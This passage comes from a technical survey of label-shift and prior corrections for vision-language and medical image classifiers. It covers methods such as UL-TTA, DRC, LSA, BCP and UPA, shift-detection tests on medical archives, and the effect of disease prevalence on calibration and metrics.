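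The result also depended on accurate priors. With priors that BBSE estimated from ten labelled images per class, OTTER did worse than plain CLIP on 13 of the 17 datasets. A version of OTTER that learns one fixed weight per class, and so can classify images one at a time, beat plain CLIP on only nine.

### Whether to raise or lower the common classes

Recent methods estimate a prior π from CLIP's predictions on unlabelled test images. Some then add a term based on log π to each score, while others subtract it.

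Suppose that CLIP's probabilities for a batch of pet photographs average 60% for cats and 40% for dogs. If CLIP is not biased towards either class, the batch probably contains more cats, and predictions for uncertain images should shift towards "cat". If the batch contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, CLIP is biased towards cats, and these predictions should shift towards "dog". The average is the same in both cases, so the direction of the correction depends on whether we assume an unbiased classifier or a balanced batch.

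**Adding log π.** Kim (2025), in *Ultra-Light Test-Time Adaptation for Vision–Language Models*, takes π as the target prior and raises the common classes. The method, UL-TTA, works as follows:

1. Classify each image as it arrives, and keep roughly the more confident half.
2. After every 64 images kept, add up the probabilities of each class so far, plus one imaginary image per class, and divide by the total. The result is π.
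3. If π is too far from equal priors, pull it back towards them.

The method also moves each class's text vector towards the images assigned to that class and adjusts the confidence of the predictions.

On DomainNet, UL-TTA raised accuracy from 55.4% to 60.1%. It reached 59.3% with the prior frozen, so the prior term added only 0.8 points. Freezing the text vectors lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. During a stream of 200,000 DomainNet images, π's KL divergence from equal priors never exceeded 0.07, which is about the divergence when half of the classes are 2.2 times as common as the other half. The experiment therefore tested only a small prior correction. The average gain over the six datasets with published results is 3.3 points. Kim gives it as 4.7, which is the gain on DomainNet.

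**Subtracting log π.** *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (Seol, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats π as a sign of CLIP's own bias towards some classes. Its method, DRC, first sorts the unlabelled images into overlapping clusters and averages the image features in each. It then subtracts a blend of these averages from each image's features, weighted by how well the image fits each cluster. This should remove what the images have in common, such as all being sketches. Next, DRC averages the predicted class probabilities over the unlabelled images, giving confident predictions more weight, and subtracts the logarithm of that average from the class scores.

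Over ten datasets, DRC beat CLIP by 4.13 points with the ViT-B/16 image network and by 5.07 with ResNet-50. With ViT-B/16, the average accuracies were:

| | No prior term | Prior term |
|---|---|---|
| Features not moved | 64.59 | 68.35 |
| Features moved | 67.01 | 68.72 |

The prior term alone gave 3.76 of the 4.13 points, and moving the features as well added only 0.37. However, the CLIP figure of 64.59 comes from an earlier paper, and some of the gain may arise because DRC uses phrases written for each dataset and averages each image with its mirror image. On the EuroSAT satellite images, recent papers report accuracies from 32.9% to 50.4% for plain CLIP with the same image network, probably in part because they word the phrases differently. A safer estimate of the prior term's effect is the 1.71 points it added after the features had been moved, since the accuracies with and without it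 both come from DRC's own pipeline.

Much of the average gain also came from EuroSAT, where the gains were 11 points for ViT-B/16 and 19 for ResNet-50. Without it, the average gains would be about 3.3 and 3.5 points. DRC does not train the network, but Seol and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the strength of the feature correction using accuracy on labelled validation images, while the prior term needs no such tuning.

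In *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning*, Han, Ye and colleagues (2026) assume that CLIP's training data were varied enough to make covariate shift a minor problem. The label shift equations also require the source priors, which are unknown, so their method, LSA, assumes they are equal. After each new image, LSA estimates the target prior by running the EM algorithm on all the predictions so far. It mixes this estimate with a prior chosen in advance, giving the estimate more weight as the stream goes on, which requires knowing how long the stream will be. Finally, it divides each class's probability by the estimated target prior π for that class and rescales.

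If the source priors are equal and π is the target prior, Bayes' rule requires multiplying by π. LSA's last step divides by π instead, so it is wrong under the method's own assumptions. In the clinic at 10% prevalence, EM would estimate the prevalence correctly, but dividing by it would raise a flagged patient's estimated risk to 98%, when the true risk is 33%. A cleared patient's estimated risk would be 53% instead of 1%, so the clinic would diagnose everyone as ill.

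LSA raised average accuracy over 13 datasets by 2.53 points with ResNet-50 and 1.32 points with ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, the gains were 2.56 and 2.49 points, respectively. LSA does not change the features, so the gains come entirely from the prior term.

The likely explanation is that the test classes were nearly balanced. For the clinic's network that doubled the odds of disease, EM estimated prevalence at 68% when it was really 50%. Dividing by that estimate cuts the odds by a factor of 2.1, which almost exactly undoes the doubling, whereas multiplying would have made the bias worse. ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Food101 and the texture dataset DTD all have equal numbers of images in each class, and Han and colleagues did not change the class frequencies of any dataset, so dividing should help on these sets.

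Results are mixed on Caltech101, where the most common class outnumbers the rarest by 49 to 1. LSA lost 0.3 points with ResNet-50 and gained 0.6 with ViT-B/16. DRC gained 0.7 with ResNet-50 and lost 1.4 with ViT-B/16, although moving the features may have caused that loss. Neither method has been tested on a single dataset resampled to several sets of priors, which would be the decisive test.

### Batches that contain only a few classes

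Other researchers have tested CLIP on skewed data using methods that move the class vectors instead of adding a prior. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large satellite image cut into patches, which may show only a few of the listed land types. They found that existing methods gained accuracy when the class mix suited their assumptions but often did worse than plain CLIP when it did not.

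Their own method, StatA, groups the images in a batch into classes and sets each class vector to

βₖ · (average image vector) + (1 − βₖ) · (text vector), with βₖ = nₖ / (nₖ + 1)

where nₖ is the number of images that the method currently assigns to class k. A class with nine images moves 90% of the way to their average, while a class with none stays at its text vector. MOON, from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, replaces the 1 in the denominator with a larger number for classes that CLIP rarely predicts with confidence, so that classes which are probably absent move less.

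Huang and colleagues tested these methods on 11 datasets in batches of 64 images. TransCLIP is an earlier method that has no such anchor to the text vectors. Average accuracy was:

| Classes in each batch | CLIP | TransCLIP | StatA | MOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 65.2 | 38.9 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| 2 to 10 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| 5 to 25 | 65.2 | 42.7 | 67.4 | 69.4 |

Here the class priors of each batch were far from equal. MOON's gain shrank from 9.4 points to about 4 as more classes appeared. On EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, MOON scored 42.9% in the last row, below CLIP's 48.3%. Both methods also encourage similar images to take the same label, so, as with LAME, part of the gain probably comes from the skew itself. The results do not show how an explicit prior term would perform on the same batches.

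### Images with several labels

A photograph of a kitchen may contain a knife, a fork and an oven. CLIP's probabilities add up to 1, so a clearly visible knife lowers the probability of a fork, even though seeing a knife should make a fork more likely.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors*, correct for this with a method called BCP. It takes the most probable label as an anchor, a, and if the anchor's probability is above 0.5, it changes the score of every other label k:

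new sₖ = sₖ + log P(k|a) − log P(k)

If forks appeared in 5% of all images but in 40% of images with knives, using a knife as the anchor would multiply the odds of "fork" relative to an uncorrected label by eight. The formula assumes that forks look the same whether or not a knife is present, which is a form of the label shift assumption.

BCP estimates both priors from CLIP's probabilities on earlier images. For each pair of labels, it multiplies the two probabilities in each image and adds up the products. The total is large when two objects often appear together, but also when CLIP often cannot tell them apart. For example, if CLIP sees an oven and splits its probability between "oven" and "refrigerator", BCP counts the image as evidence that ovens and refrigerators appear together.

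The experiments used five standard test sets and measured mean average precision, which reflects, for each label, how consistently images that contain the object score higher than images that do not. BCP raised mean average precision from 57.31 to 69.22 with ResNet-50 and from 62.61 to 71.79 with ViT-B/16. BCP does not change the features, so the gain comes from the prior term. A fixed correction for how common forks are would not change the ranking of images for "fork", so the gain must come from the part of the prior term that depends on what else is in the image.

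The correction depends on the anchor being correct. Among images with a confident anchor, the anchor was correct 85% of the time on average with ViT-B/16. Precision rose from 72.7 to 80.3 when the anchor was correct and fell from 22.2 to 21.3 when it was wrong. Using two or three anchors made results worse.

In the main tests, images arrived in random order, with each dataset's natural label frequencies. Li and colleagues also tested streams in which similar images arrived together. On the most uneven stream, average precision with ViT-B/16 fell from 71.8 to 68.7, still well above CLIP. But on NUS-WIDE, the largest of the five datasets, it fell from 52.8 to 47.0, close to CLIP's 45.7, so most of the gain over CLIP on that dataset depended on a well-mixed stream.

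### A preference that remains when the lesion is hidden

Models that write their answers can also favour certain classes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, studied MedGemma, a medical model that gives written answers to questions about images. On a set of skin photographs, the model diagnosed nearly every case of lupus erythematosus as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

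Wang and colleagues then covered the lesion in 200 images. MedGemma still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. A covered image holds little evidence for any disease, so this result is close to a direct measurement of the model's bias toward particular diagnoses. It does not give the class priors of the training data, which are not public, and the bias changes with the prompt. When the researchers prompted the model to describe the lesion before diagnosing it, the share of covered images with no diagnosis rose from 12% to 72%.

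## Tests on medical image archives that try to tell the two shifts apart

No test can identify the type of shift from unlabelled images without assumptions, but different shifts often affect a network's outputs and internal features in different ways. Researchers have tried to use these differences to tell the shifts apart in archives of labelled medical images, which they resample so that they know what has changed.

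### Comparing outputs and comparing features

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. Whole images have too many pixels for such tests to work well, so a network first reduces each image to a short list of numbers.

**Output tests**, or black box shift detection, use the deployed classifier's predicted probabilities. For each class, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the source and target cumulative distributions of that class's predicted probability. Running one test per class raises the risk of a false alarm, so the method divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests.

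**Feature tests** use the internal features of a network, which need not be the classifier. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average κ(source, source) + average κ(target, target) − 2 · average κ(source, target)

Here κ is the similarity of two images' features, which is 1 if the features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the source and target have the same distribution, images are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The tester checks whether a larger value could be due to chance by shuffling the images between the sets many times and recomputing the result each time.

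*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With 1,000 target images, the output test detected 70% of the shifts and the best MMD test detected 61%. A third test, which checks whether a trained "domain classifier" can tell source images from target images better than chance, detected 51%.

The theory behind the output test assumes label shift, but the test was better at detecting other changes. It detected moderate rotations, translations and zooms 90% of the time, but detected the removal of some or all images of one class only 40% of the time.

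### Matching the prevalence and testing again

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, combine the two kinds of test to identify the shift as well as detect it. They need a labelled reference set from the source and unlabelled target images:

1. Run an output test and a feature test. If neither finds a significant difference, report no shift.
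2. Otherwise, estimate the target prevalence by class-probability matching, the method of Wen and colleagues.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has the estimated prevalence.
4. Repeat the feature test. If the difference has disappeared, report a prevalence shift.
5. If it remains, the images have changed in some other way. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report a covariate shift.

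The preprint mistakenly defines prevalence shift as a change in p(y) that preserves p(y|x). In the version published in 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues give the standard definition, in which p(x|y) stays the same. Steps 2 to 4 make sense only with this standard definition.

The tests covered pneumonia detection on two chest X-ray archives, breast density grading on mammograms, and retinal photographs from three archives. Prevalence shifts were created by resampling the classes. For example, the share of pneumonia cases in PadChest, a Spanish X-ray archive, was raised from 4% to 20% or 30%. Covariate shifts were created by changing the share of women, the mix of scanners, or the mix of retinal archives. Each experiment was repeated 200 times with new random samples.

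The two kinds of test had different blind spots. These are the detection rates on PadChest with 1,000 target images:

| Change | Output test | Feature test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 100% | 65% |
| Share of women | 5% | 100% |
| Mix of scanners | 75% | 100% |

Output tests caught fewer than 5% of gender shifts across the chest X-ray experiments, no more than expected from false alarms. A pneumonia classifier's probabilities may hardly depend on the patient's sex, so a change in the share of women would barely affect them. Using both tests together brought the average detection rate on PadChest close to 100%. False alarms stayed near 5% on most datasets, so a hospital that tested a new batch every week would still get two or three a year.

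Identification was also fairly accurate. The procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. For changes of scanner or retinal archive, it averaged 89% with 500 images (for the mammograms, 250 examinations of four images each). Mixed shifts were harder, averaging 85% with 1,000 images and ranging from 75% for gender and prevalence on PadChest to 100% on the retinal photographs.

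These figures measure how often the procedure recognises a given shift. A hospital needs to know how often a given verdict is right, which also depends on how common each shift is. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 shifts at a hospital are scanner changes and the other 100 are prevalence shifts. With 500 images, the procedure would correctly identify 85 of the prevalence shifts and misidentify 99 of the scanner changes (11%). If it labelled all 99 as prevalence shifts, more than half of its "prevalence shift" verdicts would be wrong. This is the worst case, since it would label some of them "mixed" or "no shift" instead.

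### Why the encoder matters

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, found feature tests weaker than the alternatives. They used 130,486 retinal photographs and simulated deployment to particular groups of patients, such as only women or only people with other eye diseases. The table gives detection rates after training on 1,000 images. Domain classifiers normally used images of 512 × 512 pixels, but the MMD test used 96 × 96 because it needed too much memory at the larger size.

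| Change | Target images | Domain classifier, 512 pixels | Domain classifier, 96 pixels | MMD, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 100 | 100% | 94% | 40% |
| Lower image quality | 500 | 100% | 98% | 42% |
| Only women | 500 | 4% | 7% | 18% |

Resolution explains little of the gap, because the domain classifier still did much better on small images for the first two changes. The two studies also tested quite different versions of MMD. Koch and colleagues trained a new network for each comparison to compute the similarity measure κ, using both source and target images, and they suspect that their test was hard to train. Roschewitz and colleagues used a fixed formula for κ and extracted the features with an encoder, a network that had already been trained.

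The choice of encoder also made a large difference in Roschewitz and colleagues' own experiments. In one chest X-ray archive, the share of women fell from 44% to 25%. The MMD test missed this change when it used features from the pneumonia classifier or from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It worked much better with self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels. With these encoders, it detected 85% of all the gender shifts using 250 images and 100% using 1,000.

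A network trained only to detect pneumonia does not need to encode a patient's sex or the make of the scanner. A self-supervised encoder is not trained for a single task and keeps more of this information. An encoder trained on ImageNet photographs sometimes worked better than one trained on the same type of scan. A hospital can therefore use an existing encoder instead of training a domain classifier for every new batch.

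The encoder only partly explains the different results on sex. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, while a chest X-ray shows it fairly clearly. Koch and colleagues' domain classifier did detect the change to an all-female sample 79% of the time, but it needed 30,000 training images.

### When an image change looks like a change in prevalence

The prevalence estimate in step 2 assumes label shift, which is what the procedure is meant to check. If that assumption is false, the estimate may be wrong, and the resampled reference set would then have the wrong prevalence. Roschewitz and colleagues rely on the second feature test to reveal the problem. This works if the change in the images leaves a difference that resampling cannot remove and that appears in the encoder's features.

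Some changes leave no such difference. Suppose that half of the clinic's patients are still ill, but two in five of the ill patients now arrive so early in the disease that their X-rays look exactly like those of healthy people. The images of diseased patients have changed, so the label shift assumption no longer holds. But 30% of the images look like the old diseased images and 70% like the old healthy ones, just as if prevalence had fallen to 30%. The classifier flags 41% of patients, which gives an estimated prevalence of 30%, and the resampled reference set matches the new images perfectly. The procedure would therefore report a prevalence shift, no matter how good the encoder is.

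The clinic might then correct its probabilities for a prevalence of 30%:

| | Uncorrected risk | Corrected risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patient | 82% | 66% | 76% |
| Cleared patient | 11% | 5% | 32% |

With the earlier threshold of about 9%, the correction would lead the clinic to send the cleared patients home, although nearly a third of them are ill.

A new X-ray machine can cause another error. Suppose it lowers the flagged share while prevalence stays the same, and it also changes the encoder's features. The feature test still finds a difference after resampling, so the result depends on the output test. But the procedure chooses the estimated prevalence to reproduce the classifier's outputs. If the only output is a flag, the resampled reference set will match the new flagged share almost automatically, and the procedure will wrongly report a mixed shift. Full probabilities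 make this mistake less likely, because their whole distribution has to match.

One reviewer, whose comments are public, argued that without labels it is difficult to distinguish a change in prevalence from a model that generalises poorly to new data. Roschewitz and colleagues agreed that different shifts can have similar effects on the outputs, and said this is why they also compare features. The reviewer then recommended acceptance. Comparing features improves on testing outputs alone, but the early-stage patients show that some ambiguity remains.

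The verdicts also do not correspond exactly to the standard definitions. The procedure classifies as covariate shift any detectable image change that a new prevalence does not explain. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes new imaging equipment as a change in p(x|y) with p(y) preserved. Such a change may also alter p(y|x), which the standard definition of covariate shift holds fixed. Covariate shift can also raise prevalence, as when a clinic begins to see older patients, and the procedure could then report a mixed shift.

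The experiments on resampled archives do not test several of these problems. Like the earlier resampling benchmarks, the prevalence experiments do not change how each class looks, so they include nothing like the early-stage patients. The scanner experiments change the proportions of scanners already in the archive but do not introduce an unfamiliar one. The retinal experiments are less controlled. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists differences in scanner, prevalence and population among the same three archives, so changing their mix may change several of these at once.

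Sample size also affects the result. The procedure reports a prevalence shift when the second feature test finds nothing, which can happen because there are too few images. At 4% prevalence, a reference set of 2,000 X-rays contains about 80 cases of pneumonia. Resampling it to 30% prevalence without repeating images leaves at most about 270 images, which makes any remaining difference harder to detect. With very large samples, by contrast, even a trivial change in the images becomes statistically significant.

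### Detectable changes and harmful ones

Even when a test identifies a shift correctly, the hospital does not know whether its classifier has become less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes were drawn slightly differently, but the difference did not harm the classifier's performance.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, studied this distinction with two public chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them. A feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and an output test in 52%. The researchers then changed the features only in directions the classifier's final layer ignores, which left its predictions unchanged. The feature test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never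 did.

They also tried to predict how much each image change would harm the classifier. The average change in the classifier's predicted probabilities was the best predictor of errors in those probabilities, with less than half the error of a simple baseline. The feature measures did no better than the baseline. However, a feature measure best predicted the harm to the classifier's ability to rank patients. The right signal to monitor therefore depends on whether accurate probabilities or accurate rankings matter more.

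This matters when the procedure reports a mixed shift. Suppose that prevalence falls and a new scanner changes only features that the classifier ignores. Label shift then holds for the classifier's outputs, though not for the images, and the usual prevalence correction is right. But the procedure would also report a mixed shift when a new scanner only makes prevalence appear to fall, and the same correction would then make predictions worse. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test any corrections, so their experiments do not show how often correcting for the reported shift would improve predictions.

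### Explaining a loss of accuracy with target labels

Labels from the target data remove much of this ambiguity. The most direct test for a change in class priors compares labels from before and after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that this comparison needs fewer labels than testing whether the relation between inputs and labels has changed. At 10% prevalence, labeling 100 randomly chosen patients would give the clinic a prevalence estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

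Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, use labels to divide a loss of accuracy between different changes. Their method, DISDE, is for developers who have enough target labels to evaluate a model but not enough to train a new one. Let R_p(x) and R_q(x) be the classifier's error rates on images like x in the source and the target. The two can be compared only where both populations have such images, so DISDE defines a shared distribution that gives most weight to images common in both:

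s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Writing E for an average over the distribution in the subscript, the change in the error rate is

E_q[R_q] − E_p[R_p] = (E_s[R_p] − E_p[R_p]) + E_s[R_q − R_p] + (E_q[R_q] − E_s[R_q])

The middle term compares the two error rates on the same mix of images, so it measures the effect of a change in p(y|x). The other two terms measure the effect of a change in the mix. In practice, a domain classifier supplies the weights that adjust the source and target images to the shared mix.

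The method can also group cases by something other than the image, including the true class. In the clinic, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10% under label shift raises the error rate from 15% to 19%. Here is how DISDE would divide those 4 percentage points:

| Source of the change | Grouped by flag | Grouped by true class |
|---|---|---|
| Different mix of groups | −9.2 | +4.0 |
| Different error rate within groups | +13.2 | 0 |
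| Total | +4.0 | +4.0 |

When patients are grouped by true class, the whole loss comes from the new class mix, as label shift predicts. Under covariate shift on the flag, the zero would appear in the first column instead. With labels, the clinic could therefore distinguish the two explanations that fitted its unlabelled data equally well. It would need a fair number of them, since 200 random patients would include only about 20 ill ones, and the sensitivity measured on those 20 would have a standard error of about 7 points. A zero shows only that the error rates within each class have stayed the same, and the images may still have changed.

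Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to satellite photographs, training on images from before 2013 and testing on images from 2016 onwards. They compared an ordinary network with DANN, which aligns source and target features adversarially. DANN lost less accuracy to changes in the distribution of features but more to changes in the relation between features and labels, and it did no better overall. One would expect the second loss to grow if alignment had mixed up the classes.

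An average can also hide a large loss of accuracy in one group of patients. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore first test whether any sufficiently large subgroup has lost much accuracy, and whether a change in the inputs or in p(y|x) is responsible. If so, they test which variables could explain the loss.

In one example, a model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The method found a subgroup, 42% of the new patients, in which accuracy had fallen by 15.4 points. It flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

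That model used 27 recorded variables, each with a clear meaning. A single pixel has no such meaning, so to explain a loss on X-rays the same way, someone would first have to describe each image by concepts such as blur or the patient's position.

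## The effect of changed disease prevalence on medical image classifiers

If only the prevalence of a disease has changed, a hospital's classifier still ranks patients as well as before, but the probabilities it reports, the cut-off that turns them into decisions, and the accuracy figures from its development can all be wrong. Godau and colleagues measured all three problems.

### What goes wrong when only the prevalence changes

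Researchers collected 30 public classification tasks that used X-rays, MRI scans, retinal photographs and images from endoscopes and microscopes. The datasets ranged from 1,200 to 121,583 images and from two to eight classes. For each task, they trained a network, kept one test set with equal numbers of each class to represent development, and held back 30% of the images to represent deployment. They resampled the deployment images so that the ratio of the most common class to the rarest ranged from 1:1 to 10:1. Because this changed only the class proportions, the label shift assumption held by construction.

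The probabilities became less accurate as the imbalance grew, and temperature scaling did not fix this. In the clinic example, a flagged patient's risk falls from 82% to 33%, a change temperature scaling cannot make because it never moves a two-class probability across 50%. Godau and colleagues' recalibration, which combines class offsets with weighted development images, kept the calibration error close to zero at every imbalance they tested. Offsets without the weights were not enough, because unweighted development images contain no information about the new prevalence.

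Decisions also got worse, because cut-offs tuned at the old prevalence were no longer the best. On the 24 two-class tasks, choosing the more probable class after recalibration gave nearly the best possible accuracy at every level of class imbalance. With all mistakes weighted equally, recalibration reduced this rule's error rate by 25% on average, which would take an error rate of 16% down to 12%.

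The third problem is that many common measures of performance depend on prevalence. For the clinic's classifier, with the same cut-off throughout, they are:

| Measure | 50% of patients ill | 10% of patients ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 81% |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 33% |
| F1 score | 0.86 | 0.49 |
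| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill. The F1 score combines it with sensitivity, and the Matthews coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true classes. The values in the last three rows fall sharply, although the classifier classifies ill and healthy patients as before.

In the experiments, accuracy on the deployment images differed from accuracy on the development test set by up to 0.18 without recalibration and up to 0.41 with it. For the F1 score, the largest differences were 0.46 without recalibration and 0.35 with it. Recalibration widened the accuracy gap even though it improved the classifier for its new population, because a classifier recalibrated for a 10 to 1 imbalance strongly favours the common class. If it always chose that class, it would be right on 91% of the deployment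 images and 50% of a balanced test set, a gap of 0.41.

Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost as a measure that avoids this:

EC = Σⱼ q(j) Σₖ c(j, k) R(j, k)

Here R(j, k) is the share of class j images that the classifier assigns to class k, and c(j, k) is the cost of doing so. The developer measures R on labelled development images and takes q from an estimate of the new prevalence. With the earlier costs, the clinic's expected cost at 10% prevalence is 0.28 per patient. The developer doesn't need labelled target images, as long as label shift holds and R stays the same.

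Their workflow puts these pieces in order:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the new setting, and check that the disease causes the appearance of the image.
2. Recalibrate the classifier for that prevalence.
3. Calculate its expected cost with the new prevalence.
4. For each patient, choose the decision with the lowest expected cost.
5. Validate the result on real data from the new setting.

Few researchers were taking such steps. Of 53 studies that Godau and colleagues examined, all published between January 2020 and early March 2023 and using the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration, and about three quarters did not report how they turned probabilities into decisions. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, also reports that prevalence can be estimated accurately and reliably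 from data. That would make the first step much easier, but the results of tests with new scanners are less encouraging.

### Rare diseases and false alarms

A change in prevalence has the most severe consequences when a disease is common in the test set and rare in practice. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), by Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, reports on RARE25, a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. Doctors examine patients with this condition regularly, and nearly all the images show no such changes.

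The hidden test set had 23,176 normal images and 3,232 with cancerous changes, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The organisers also drew 1,000 resampled test sets with a ratio of 100 to 1, which they considered realistic. They compared the models' positive predictive values at the cut-off where each model detected 90% of the images with cancerous changes. The winning model had a positive predictive value of 32% on the full test set but 3.5% at 100 to 1, or about 28 false alarms for every true finding.

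Prevalence alone accounts for nearly all of this difference. A predictive value of 32% on the full set implies that the model flagged about 27% of normal images. With 100 normal images for each diseased one, the same error rates would give a predictive value of 3.3%.

The winning team used Godau and colleagues' method to recalibrate its model for the expected 100 to 1 ratio. This probably did not help it win, because recalibrating a combined score does not change the order of the images, and the competition set the cut-off by sensitivity. Recalibration would matter to a doctor who wanted to know a patient's actual risk. Only two of the 11 teams explicitly recalibrated their models.

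In RARE25, the mix of medical centres changed along with the prevalence. The training images came from two Dutch centres, and the validation and test images came from 12. One team's model had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.95 in cross-validation and 0.77 on a separate development set. Apart from chance variation, a change in prevalence does not affect this measure, so the drop must have another cause, likely differences between the centres' images.

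A classifier's positive predictive value can be much higher on a balanced benchmark than in use, where the disease may be rarer. In *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization*, Dehbi, Hamou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find infected blood cells in a collection where half the cells were infected. At the cut-off they chose for screening, the network caught 97% of infected cells, and its other published scores imply a positive predictive value of about 92%. If only one cell in 100 were infected, the same error rates would give a value of about 10%. Dehbi and colleagues warn that users must recalculate predictive values for local prevalence.

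### A thyroid study with unequal cohorts

In the studies so far, researchers chose the prevalence themselves. Sherif, Elsayed and Deif (2026), in *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, instead used two groups of patients whose prevalence already differed. The groups came from the official split of ThyroidXL, a public collection of thyroid ultrasound images with pathologist-confirmed diagnoses. In this split, 26.1% of the 3,354 development patients and 47.8% of the 739 test patients had cancer.

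Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.0059 on the development patients. With the same temperature, the error on the test patients was 0.0391. Sherif and colleagues then corrected for the new prevalence by multiplying every patient's predicted odds of cancer by about 2.6. The error fell by 39%, to 0.0238.

After the correction, the calibration error was still four times the development figure. Some of this excess may be due to chance, since measured calibration error tends to be larger in smaller samples, but other differences between the groups could also contribute. The correction lowered the calibration error from 0.096 to 0.075 among patients with cancer but raised it from 0.015 to 0.028 among those without.

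The correction would also have changed very few decisions. A corrected probability of 50% corresponds to an uncorrected one of about 28%. With a cut-off of 50%, the uncorrected model missed 28 cancers and raised two false alarms. With a cut-off of 20%, it missed 24 and raised six. Both cut-offs gave 30 mistakes, so a cut-off of 28% could change that total by at most four. The model separates the two classes so well that few patients receive intermediate probabilities, and a prior correction can change the diagnosis only for those patients.

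The study's conditions were easier than real deployment. The correction used the true prevalence among the test patients, which a hospital would not know in advance. Both groups also came from the same collection, so the study does not show what happens when prevalence changes at a working clinic.

### When the scanner changes too

When a hospital replaces its scanner, the classifier's scores may shift even if prevalence stays the same. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) proposed a correction for this case that needs no labels, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. UPA replaces each new score with the old score of the same rank. For example, an image that scores higher than 90% of images on the new scanner gets the score that was higher than 90% of those on the old one. This keeps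 the patients in the same order, and the classifier flags the same share of them as it did with the old scanner.

Unsupervised prediction alignment (UPA) was tested on mammograms, with a model whose cut-off made sensitivity and specificity equal on one manufacturer's scanners. On a second manufacturer's scanners, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was only 0.30, and UPA raised it to 0.65. On scanners from two other manufacturers, the index hardly changed, but UPA largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Data from about 250 patients on the new scanner were enough for this correction.

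The largest gain was on images that all came from Hungary, while the other images came from the United Kingdom. One referee points out in the published *Peer Review File* that the patients, as well as the scanners, may therefore have differed.

UPA assumes that prevalence is roughly the same before and after the change. Suppose the clinic keeps its old scanner but prevalence falls from 50% to 10%. As with aligned features, UPA would adjust the scores until the classifier again flagged 55% of patients. Specificity would then fall from 80% to at most 50%.

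UPA's assumption that prevalence stays constant is much safer in screening, where the disease is rare and most flagged images are false positives. If sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, doubling the prevalence from 2.5% to 5% raises the share of images flagged from 21.5% to 23%, so UPA would make only a small unnecessary adjustment. In the mammogram datasets, the share of images with cancer ranged from about 1.8% to 2.5%.

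At another referee's request, Roschewitz and colleagues added an experiment in which only prevalence changed. The more prevalence changed, the more UPA altered the scores, even though they needed no correction. The researchers present this effect as a way to detect a change, but advise against applying UPA automatically when the cause is unknown. They suggest monitoring the patient population and delaying the correction by a few days so that someone can investigate.

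In *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) tested what happens when the scanner and the prevalence both change. The task was to tell dividing cells in breast tumours from similar-looking cells. They trained small networks on images from two scanners and tested them on a third, then removed some cells from the test set to change the proportion that were dividing. The table gives F1 scores for one of the networks, averaged over three choices of test scanner. Because F1 depends on prevalence, only scores in the same column are comparable.

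| Correction | Natural share (35–43%) | 20% dividing | 60% dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | 0.609 | 0.784 |
| UPA | 0.760 | 0.566 | 0.771 |
| EM | 0.552 | 0.411 | 0.705 |
| BBSE | 0.545 | 0.410 | 0.720 |
| Match a larger network | 0.762 | 0.646 | 0.832 |
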